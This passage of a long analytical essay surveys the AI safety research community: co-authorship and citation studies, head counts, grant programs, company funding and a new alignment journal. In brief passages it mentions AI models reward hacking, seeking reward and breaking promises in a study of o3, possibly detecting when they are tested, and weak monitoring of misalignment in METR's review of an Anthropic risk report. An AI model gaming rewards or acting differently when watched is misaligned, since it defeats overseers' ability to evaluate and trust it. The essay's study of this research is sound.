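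Computer scientists and economists share a problem, since both take what people want as given and ask what happens when the reward differs from it. Skalse and colleagues need a true reward before they can call a proxy hackable, and Holmstrom and Milgrom need to know what the work is worth to the employer. Philosophers question that starting point, but so far they have changed the mathematics very little. If people can't put some of their values on one scale, designers need a different kind of objective, and a better set of weights won't help. Edelman and colleagues say their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

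## How connected the research communities are

The exchange of ideas about reward hacking doesn't show whether computer scientists, economists and philosophers belong to one community, because researchers can borrow an idea without meeting the people who had it. Wang and Huang, for example, only had to read Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model to apply it to AI. Several groups have tried to measure connections between research communities by counting citations, shared words and co-authorships. Most of these studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, meaning research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI. Ties to economics and philosophy have been studied much less.

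### Eight clusters of citations

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is the source of CSET's count of AI safety papers. Toner and Acharya used CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters according to their citations. They drew up a list of keywords, such as "safe exploration" and "reward learning", from three overviews of the field. Among clusters made up mostly of AI papers, they found 42 in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then sampled papers from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40% of the sample was relevant to safety, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

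Three of the clusters (6,154 papers) dealt with robustness, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car read it as a speed limit sign. Two clusters (5,004 papers) dealt with interpretability. The last three (4,039 papers) dealt with reward learning, within research on how people and robots interact. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning was an awkward fit because much of it aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. Their estimates of relevance are rough. For one reward-learning cluster, they give 81% in one table and 56% in another.

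They also found a ninth cluster, with 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, many of them philosophical. Its most-cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, more surprisingly, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda meant to turn philosophical worries into experiments.

Toner and Acharya call AI safety a "research field (or set of research fields)", and the number of clusters doesn't show whether it is one field or several. Their map had nearly 2,000 AI clusters containing 1.9 million papers, an average of fewer than 1,000 each, so a body of 15,000 papers would probably have been split among several clusters even if its writers were closely connected. A better test would be how often the safety clusters cite each other compared with how often they cite other AI clusters, but Toner and Acharya don't give that figure. Their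 map suggests that, around 2021, people working on reward learning were closer to roboticists than to people working on adversarial examples.

### The words that papers share

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked at vocabulary instead of citations. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. After removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, they had 383.

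They mapped which terms tended to appear in the same abstracts and found four groups. The largest concerned people and society, with words like "trust" and "accountability". The others concerned safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training a system on labeled examples), and adversarial attacks. They also sorted the papers into eight types of risk, from the most common to the least:

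- noisy or unusual data
- lack of monitoring
- misspecified systems
- lack of control over what a system does
- unsafe exploration
- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change over time
- undesirable behavior, which includes the few papers on existential risk

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety should be pluralist, meaning open to people with different motives, methods and views of the risks. They argue that tying the field to extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures in general. They don't want less work on existential risk. Their argument is reasonable, but the paper counts show only that many kinds of safety work exist, not that talk of extinction has driven anyone away.

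The search also affected the result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that cope with bad data, so it isn't surprising that noisy data ranked first. The search had no terms for fairness, bias or interpretability, so it would find a paper on one of those subjects only if the paper also used one of the three safety words. The preference for peer-reviewed work excluded most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss catastrophic risk at length. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this gap, but it matters a lot for a claim about how much of the field is concerned with extinction. The search also ended just before a surge in publications. Silva counted 160 safety papers at ten conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025.

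Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) dealt with some of these problems in a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compared 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints, with 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. The ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, so some of the differences may be due to these sources rather than the fields themselves.

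Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two sides deal with each other: attacking each other, ignoring each other, sharing a conference while talking past each other, or working together on shared problems without hiding their disagreements. They recommend the last, but don't measure how common each one is. They say that connecting the communities themselves would require anthropological or sociological research.

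### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied the researchers themselves in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025 and published in July 2026. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

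Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They labelled each author the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers. They then linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with just one paper in the collection.

One study mainly measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. If the two groups were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

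To check that their results weren't due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks with no real divide between the groups. In one, they kept the record of who wrote with whom but reassigned the group labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the author was linked to. They generated about a thousand networks each way, and the real network was more divided than almost all of them.

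There is some divide between safety and ethics research, but it looks much less severe in the study's table of authors. Of the 4,564 people in the network with two or more papers, 27% had used only the vocabulary of safety, 22% only that of ethics, and 51% both. Those who used both usually did so in separate papers, since only 9.5% of the papers combined the two.

Although 51% of authors are mixed, 83% of collaborations stay on one side, apparently because of how the calculation treated the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own group. Those figures fit a count with only two groups. For every 100 links between safety and ethics, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group.

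Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% homophily as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one subject can't be right, because the calculation must have put mixed authors on one side or the other. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author had a paper together in this collection, its keywords would count toward both their records, and at least one of them would become mixed. Without mixed authors, there would therefore be no links between the sides, and homophily would be 100%.

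The measure also produces some homophily by construction, because the same papers determine both the labels and the links. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, tosses a coin to choose the subject of each, and gets the label of the majority. No one prefers co-authors with the same label. But two people who wrote a safety paper together each have a 75% chance of getting the safety label, so their labels will match 62.5% of the time rather than 50%. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference, so the real network can show more homophily than the shuffled ones even if researchers have no such preference.

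Keyword errors probably have the opposite effect, because stray matches make specialists look mixed. "Validation" is on the safety list, so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results can count as mixed. A paper that mentions "AI transparency" matches both lists, because the safety list has that phrase and the ethics list has "transparency". In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, and its judgments closely matched those of human readers, but the labels in the network still came from the keywords. The true share of people who work on both sides is therefore probably below 51%.

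In Roytburg and Miller's results, 5% of authors account for over 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. The most prominent claim after the 83.1% figure gives this as 5% of papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
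|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing 100 top authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing 200 top authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 88.1% is barely higher than the 86.4% found when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific authors hold this network together, and they would be just as important to the links between any two groups in it. Roytburg and Miller's figures also don't support their further claim that the bridge between safety and ethics is unusually fragile. They argue that the connections collapse faster than in the null models when the top authors are removed, but the share falls about as fast in the shuffled networks as in the real one, and faster in the rewired ones.

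The number of steps between researchers gives better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This gap is modest, and at seven steps it is no longer statistically significant. Ethics researchers are also less often connected to each other than to safety researchers. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. Part of the apparent separation between the two fields may therefore be due to AI ethics researchers working in smaller, more scattered groups.

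It also matters who counts as a safety researcher. Silva reclassified 4,317 of the same papers using the narrower definition of safety from companies' frontier frameworks. 81.1% of the ethics papers kept their label, but only 27.3% of the safety papers did. Silva relabeled most of the other safety papers as work on reliability or general machine learning. The network is therefore weak evidence about people who study catastrophic risk, who could be much more or much less isolated than its average author.

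Silva's own count suggests that ethics researchers have plenty of chances to hear about safety work, while safety researchers have fewer chances to hear about ethics work. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences, as did 97.1% of safety papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. A safety researcher who never goes to an ethics conference will therefore miss about a third of the ethics papers.

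### Ties to economics and philosophy

The network study covers twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI security and AI ethics, so it doesn't measure how well AI safety is connected to economics or philosophy. Some philosophers and social scientists attend the ethics conferences, but economists and philosophers mostly publish in journals. Jones's growth model in *American Economic Review: Insights* and the philosophy fellows' special issue of *Philosophical Studies* would both be missing from the study.

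*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists a wide range of subjects that people have applied to alignment, and quotes an earlier paper that recommends economics and political science for problems of "information, commitment and social choice". Reviews like this show that ideas have moved between fields, or that someone thinks they should, but not whether researchers from those fields, such as economists, were involved.

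Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, come closest to measuring how connected the research communities are. They checked the earlier publications of each author of 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They then sorted the authors into three broad areas: computer science and engineering, natural science and medicine, and social science and the humanities. They assigned an author to one area if at least 90% of that author's earlier papers were in it, and to two areas otherwise. They also trained a program to recognize sentences about ethical or social concerns, which included safety along with fairness, health care, misinformation and other topics.

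Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar asked a question about society in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the share of all sentences about social concerns that came from teams of computer scientists rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, even though their share of all papers did not change significantly. Over the same period, the share of these sentences from teams that combined computer science with social science or the humanities fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

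That fall somewhat overstates how much social scientists' involvement declined. The 3.8% leaves out teams that also had a natural scientist or a doctor, and some of those teams included social scientists. Markus and colleagues also put economists, philosophers, lawyers and historians in one group, and they studied all AI research with a social side. An economist could have left AI safety and a philosopher joined it without changing their numbers. Still, their result makes it less safe to assume that a paper on a social question had a social scientist among its authors.

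A proper study of AI safety would need to cover conference papers, economics and philosophy journals, working papers and online forums. It would label authors by their training or earlier publications, so that the labels didn't depend on the papers being studied. Labelling them by employer would make a philosopher at Anthropic look like a computer scientist. The researchers would count joint papers for each pair of disciplines and compare each count with the number expected if authors chose co-authors at random, because the disciplines differ so much in size. If 90% of safety authors were computer scientists, an economist who chose at random would find that about 90% of their co-authors were computer scientists. An actual figure of 30% would mean that economists mostly worked with each other.

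A measure of how connected the fields are would have to include citations as well as joint papers, because much of the borrowing happens without collaboration. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) measured both between pairs of fields in research on explaining AI decisions. When computer scientists in that area cited philosophy, a short list of papers received 32% of the citations. A similar result in AI safety would suggest that computer scientists knew a few famous works of philosophy rather than followed the subject. Someone would still have to read a sample of the papers to find out whether the philosophy had changed the research or was only mentioned in the introduction.

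### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of the field's size vary by a factor of ten or more, mainly because people count different things. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. (Two people who each work half time make one full-time equivalent.) The same writer estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, but part of the increase comes from adding organizations that the earlier list had missed.

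The writer listed organizations known for AI safety and estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications, ending with "an intuitive guess". The technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Readers questioned these figures, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new version had raised the estimates for earlier years, and calculated that, if the pattern continued, the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The writer replied that a change of method explained some of the increase.

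Some of the 1,100 are not researchers. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, but it leaves out most academics who study AI safety alongside something else. According to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, counting staff at the big laboratories and universities.

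Roytburg and Miller counted even more people by looking at conference papers. They found 9,634 authors with a pure safety record, about 16 times the number of technical full-time equivalents. Most authors in their collection had only one paper there, and many of the safety papers were about ordinary reliability. The count includes a student who once helped make an image classifier more robust, but leaves out an economist who has spent years on AI catastrophe and publishes only in economics journals.

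Like the conference studies, the list of organizations doesn't show people's disciplines. It groups technical organizations by subject, such as interpretability or AI control, and non-technical ones by activity, such as governance or advocacy, so it can't show how many philosophers or economists there are. Only two of the technical organizations, with about five people each, are categorized as "interdisciplinary".

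## How the work is funded, reviewed and published

Counts of staff and co-authors show who already works on AI safety. Grants also show whom funders want to bring into the field, because funders usually have to describe what they are looking for before anyone applies. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI, is a good example to follow from call for applications to grant, because it aimed to attract researchers who had never worked on AI safety.

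### From call to grant

The Alignment Project fund opened on July 30, 2025, with £15 million. Its first backers included the British and Canadian AI institutes, two British research agencies, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and two companies that sell AI, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grants would typically be £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon would add free computing, and private investors might fund commercial ideas.

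In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. AISI arranged its questions by discipline, so that an economist could go straight to the economics without reading about neural networks first. (The problem lists for theorists and economists described earlier come from this call.)

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget, plus links to five earlier pieces of work. AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", who helped refine the plan. A panel that didn't include the sponsors assessed the full proposals.

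Sponsors help outsiders most. An economist may have a good theorem about persuasion without knowing which of its assumptions fail for a language model, and a sponsor can point this out before the panel meets. But applicants have a strong reason to accept whatever the sponsor suggests, so the arrangement probably pulls unusual proposals toward AISI's existing views. Keeping sponsors off the panel stops them from approving their own favorites, but it doesn't restore ideas that applicants have already dropped.

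The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About seven in eight applicants were rejected on the basis of a page or two, before they could work with a sponsor. Six in ten of those who worked with a sponsor were funded. The published timetable allowed one week for the first round of judging. Newcomers with good ideas but the wrong vocabulary needed help before that round, but sponsors helped only afterwards.

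By the time AISI announced the winners in February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft also joined. One award funds five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany for two years to study whether models can detect that they are being tested.

The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced a second round for the summer of 2026. A later notice on the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. The fund therefore stands at a little over £27 million, all from one round. This is awkward for a program meant to change what people work on, because an economist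 who read the call, spent half a year learning the subject and missed the first deadline has no second round to apply to.

### Which disciplines won

Economists lead at least two of the 60 projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, known for their work on information design, are studying how to write rules for AI systems that balance usefulness against safety. Part of their project concerns "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget what it has seen, but an employer can't do this to an employee, so the standard theory offers little guidance on when forgetting would help. Another award went to Piotr Dworczak and Alex Smolin for work on trust and misalignment between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Dworczak and Smolin also studied when a possibly misaligned adviser is still worth listening to.

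Theorists from other fields also won AI Alignment Project awards. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses catastrophic risk. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists him on a second project, about what data an AI would need to learn people's honest preferences. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are testing a training method whose end point follows a known probability distribution. With today's methods, developers can't forecast how likely a network is to settle on a given solution.

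The AI Security Institute names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded. The list doesn't mention philosophy, though it ends with "and more". The fund has seven outside advisers. Four are university computer scientists, and the others are the head of a safety nonprofit, a Google DeepMind researcher and a psychologist. None holds a post in economics or philosophy, so economists have taken part in the fund as grantees but not as advisers.

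Bergemann and Morris, the economists who won, were new to the subject, but they are senior professors who can apply existing tools to a new problem. AISI asked for a track record, and a doctoral student in economics with the same idea would have had much less to show.

### Private donors

Private donors spend far more than the Alignment Project does. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

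| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
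| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, would give away nearly 30 times the Alignment Project's total funding in a single year. But the comparison depends heavily on what is counted. When the Alignment Project opened with £15 million (about $20 million), Transformer, a news site about AI, calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer also disclosed that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety.

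Private funders lean toward experiments. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants to the call for technical research from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes 21 areas, most of them hands-on work with language models. It warns of "a high bar" for a few, including "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", which is roughly what the philosophers in the 2023 fellowship worked on. The high bar may be sensible, since weak conceptual papers are easy to write and hard to tell from good ones, but it means that the field's largest funder was less eager for applications from philosophers than from engineers. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) also sets priorities for technical research, on the grounds that building advanced AI resembles alchemy more than a mature science.

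People who can judge proposals are scarcer than money. By the Bulletin's count, the OpenAI Foundation has two staff members for AI safety, or $125 million in expected grants per person, compared with less than $4 million per person at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs a program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy that considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because FAR.AI can't evaluate more. Nomination saves time, but experts nominate people they know, which excludes, for example, an economist whom nobody in AI safety has met but who could have applied through an open call.

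### Money from AI companies

Much of this funding comes from AI companies or from people who own parts of them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic back the Alignment Project directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million supported by AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic also invested.

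The link strengthened on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Not all of that will go to AI safety, but nonprofits are already preparing to grow.

Critics responded within days, and most of them criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and that supplies many of the field's donors and staff. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the money increasingly goes to other effective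 altruists. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to the number of newly rich Anthropic employees who belong to the movement or sympathize with it.

People, as well as money, move between funders and companies. Joe Carlsmith, who set out the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, and that he spoke only for himself.

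Donors are more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than to suppress findings, and nothing above shows that a donor has ever suppressed one. A foundation whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company becomes poorer if its grantees persuade governments to halt that company's work, so its staff may find such proposals less appealing, even without bad intentions. Gifts in kind narrow the choice of questions further. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own product, to people who study the safety of downloadable models. The credits are valuable to researchers who want to train models, but they don't help an economist working on a theorem about liability or a philosopher who doubts that anyone should build the next model.

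OpenAI has responded to the charge of influence by saying that its gift won't affect how the Alignment Project chooses projects and only increases how many it can support, as Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports. That's credible because AISI runs the selection. However, the guidance for the first round let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's promise would be easier to rely on if the rules prohibited it from influencing the selection.

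There is also a good argument that companies should pay, because they create the risk and, by the usual logic of externalities, should bear its cost. By that standard the sums are tiny. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the spending on faster AI, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 0.001% of that valuation. Companies can therefore pay too little even while researchers depend on them too much. A compulsory levy, spent by a public body in which the companies had no vote, would address both problems better than larger donations.

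### Where the papers go

Researchers need a venue where their results will be checked and read. The choice matters more in AI safety than in an older field because no single venue suits everybody. In their plans for the new Alignment Journal, the founders identify a problem with each existing option.

| Venue | Speed | Depth of review | Value to a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint (a paper posted online before review) | Days | None before posting | Some, mostly by showing who was first |
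| Online forum | Hours | Deep for a few popular posts, little for the rest | Low in universities |
| Machine-learning conference | Months, with fixed deadlines | Several reviewers, often rushed | High in computer science |
| Company report | When the company chooses | Up to the company | High in industry |
| Journal in an established discipline | Often a year or more | Careful about method, often unfamiliar with alignment | High within that discipline |

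Work in the fast venues is checked only after it appears, by anyone who chooses to do so. For instance, the attempt to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 was one person's course project. Some volunteers also try to sort the field's output. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on a pass through every alignment preprint on the main server, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter. The review states that its writers aren't specialists in most of this work and spent about two hours on each entry. It can help newcomers find papers, but that is far too little scrutiny to catch mistakes in them.

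Established outlets also miss some mistakes. The apparent mismatch between costs and benefits in Jones's estimate of how much to spend on AI safety was in the working paper and remained in the version published in a collection edited by three economists. A reader with a calculator can find this sort of problem, but a machine-learning reviewer wouldn't think to look for it, and an economist reading quickly might trust such an experienced modeler.

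Different hiring standards discourage collaboration across the three disciplines. Computer scientists get jobs largely through conference papers, whereas economists and philosophers need articles in their own fields' journals. If a researcher from each discipline writes a paper together, no venue will help all three of their careers.

### A review no journal could do

Some of the most important claims about AI safety are never submitted to a journal. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, in which it argued that, as of July 2026, their misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. On October 20, the evaluation group METR published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

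METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

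An ordinary referee couldn't have reached that last conclusion, because it depended on material that the company doesn't publish. A journal would have rejected the report for its poor argument, even though its conclusion was probably true. Readers deciding how much to trust Anthropic's next model need to know both things. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, that is no reassurance about more capable ones.

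A weakness of METR's kind of review is that it needs the company's cooperation. Unlike a journal, which can refuse to print a paper whose data the reviewers can't see, METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. If Anthropic stopped sharing material, METR could do little except say so.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is the most serious attempt so far to give alignment research its own journal. In 2026 it announced its boards and began inviting selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The physicist Jess Riedel and the statistician Dan MacKinlay run its operations. Eight senior editors decide what it publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped bring incomplete contract theory to AI, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Van Roy. Seven advisers stay out of editorial decisions but may hear complaints against the editors.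 The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist on OpenAI's safety team.

The journal expects each paper to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can pass this test, and so can a philosophical argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong". Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of power can predict what a random agent will choose passes because it isn't about any existing system. A bias audit of one company's hiring model fails because it would have nothing to report without that model.

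It is harder to predict whether the journal would accept the reward-seeking study of OpenAI's o3. The journal's editors say they will decline studies of models' tendencies that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance, but they also invite "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems". The study's figures for broken promises describe o3 and will matter less as people forget that model, but its method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader would remain useful. The decision could depend on whether the paper presents the figures or the method first.

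The deletion test is a good way to choose papers that people will still want to read in ten years, but a poor guide to what matters this month. Whether Mythos 5 would attack a real software project is a question about a single model, but it was urgent for anybody about to use it. Evidence about individual models will have to keep coming from company reports, government institutes and groups like METR.

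Papers that pass the test must also meet three criteria. The claims must be correct, with serious caveats stated prominently, in the abstract if necessary. The paper must add to our understanding of intelligent systems, so a better benchmark score isn't enough. It should also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, a much higher standard than being useful to someone eventually. As AI systems produce more proofs, this last criterion will probably matter more in selecting papers than the editors first expected.

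The editors would like more negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published papers, and failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the writer can explain the failure. Few journals publish these. They would be especially useful for problems like side effects, where researchers have tried many formulas and newcomers risk rediscovering why earlier ones didn't work.

### What the journal leaves out

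Welcome subjects include mechanism design, social choice, decision theory and moral philosophy, even metaethics. For now the editors are unlikely to review work on governance, ethics, the effects of AI on society, cognitive science, human-AI interaction or practical security, but they may consider these subjects as the board grows.

The journal is open to three disciplines, but only to part of each. Bergemann and Morris could submit a theorem about AI systems that forget. Jones's growth models would probably not get in, because they concern what society should do about AI rather than how it works. A philosopher could submit a paper on whether an alignment method depends on moral facts existing, but would have more trouble with one on who has the right to control AI. The Alignment Project funds cognitive science, but a psychologist with one of its grants studying how well people judge debates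 between AI systems may have to publish elsewhere.

The journal covers alignment, which is narrower than AI safety, and its eight editors can't competently judge everything, so its limited scope isn't necessarily a fault. But the closest thing the field has to its own journal excludes much of what the broad definition of AI safety includes. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main scholarly society for computer scientists, has a new journal on AI security and privacy that should take some of the security papers. No similar journal has appeared for economists who study races between AI companies.

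### Paying the reviewers

Most journals don't pay reviewers, who often take months. The Alignment Journal plans to pay them, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would get $600 for a standard review delivered a week early, or $1,200 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early. Writing the "reviewer abstract" as well would add $300 to the $1,200.

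The reviewer abstract is perhaps the journal's best idea. Reviewers normally spend days on a paper, and then the public learns only that the journal accepted it. At this journal, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs, published beside the authors' own abstract, on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. The authors don't have to agree with it. If they find the wording unacceptable and the editor can't find a compromise, they can withdraw the paper.

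The founders tried both ideas on a smaller scale at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered up to $500 per reviewer and spent about $850 per paper. They had worried about fights over the reviewer abstracts but saw very few. The first reviews came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies. That might mean the journal should pay for the whole exchange, not just the opening report. But the conference's deadlines also hurried the first reviews along, so the trial can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of deadlines.

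The journal's founders think spending about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that editors might overpay their friends and that outsiders might see the payments as one more way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Many government employees, including those at AISI, can't accept the fee, so the journal will offer to donate it to a charity of their choice, which is a weaker incentive.

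The journal's charitable funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which paid for the first year and also backs the Alignment Project, and from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Van Roy edits the journal, holds Alignment Project grants and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, advises the journal. Someone who falls out with this group could find that the same few people influence the grants, the reviews and the journal, though some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, and many of these people are there because they are good at the work.

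### Would a separate journal isolate the field?

The idea of an alignment journal is several years older than this one, and many researchers opposed it when they debated it online. Some thought it would cut AI safety off from the rest of AI research and hurt the careers of anyone who published there, because a narrow new journal counts for little with hiring committees. One cited an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, which some safety researchers treated as a place for papers that couldn't get in anywhere better. Another pointed out that people worried about extreme risks often chose their topics because universities neglected them, so a journal that made those topics respectable would give prestige to work that its readers valued partly for being unfashionable.

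Supporters answered that computer scientists build their careers on conference papers, so they would lose nothing by publishing longer versions in a journal. The Alignment Journal accepts such versions if they add a lot. One opponent thought the case for a journal might get stronger within a few years, once conferences were turning away many good safety papers and enough professors worked on the subject to give a journal some standing.

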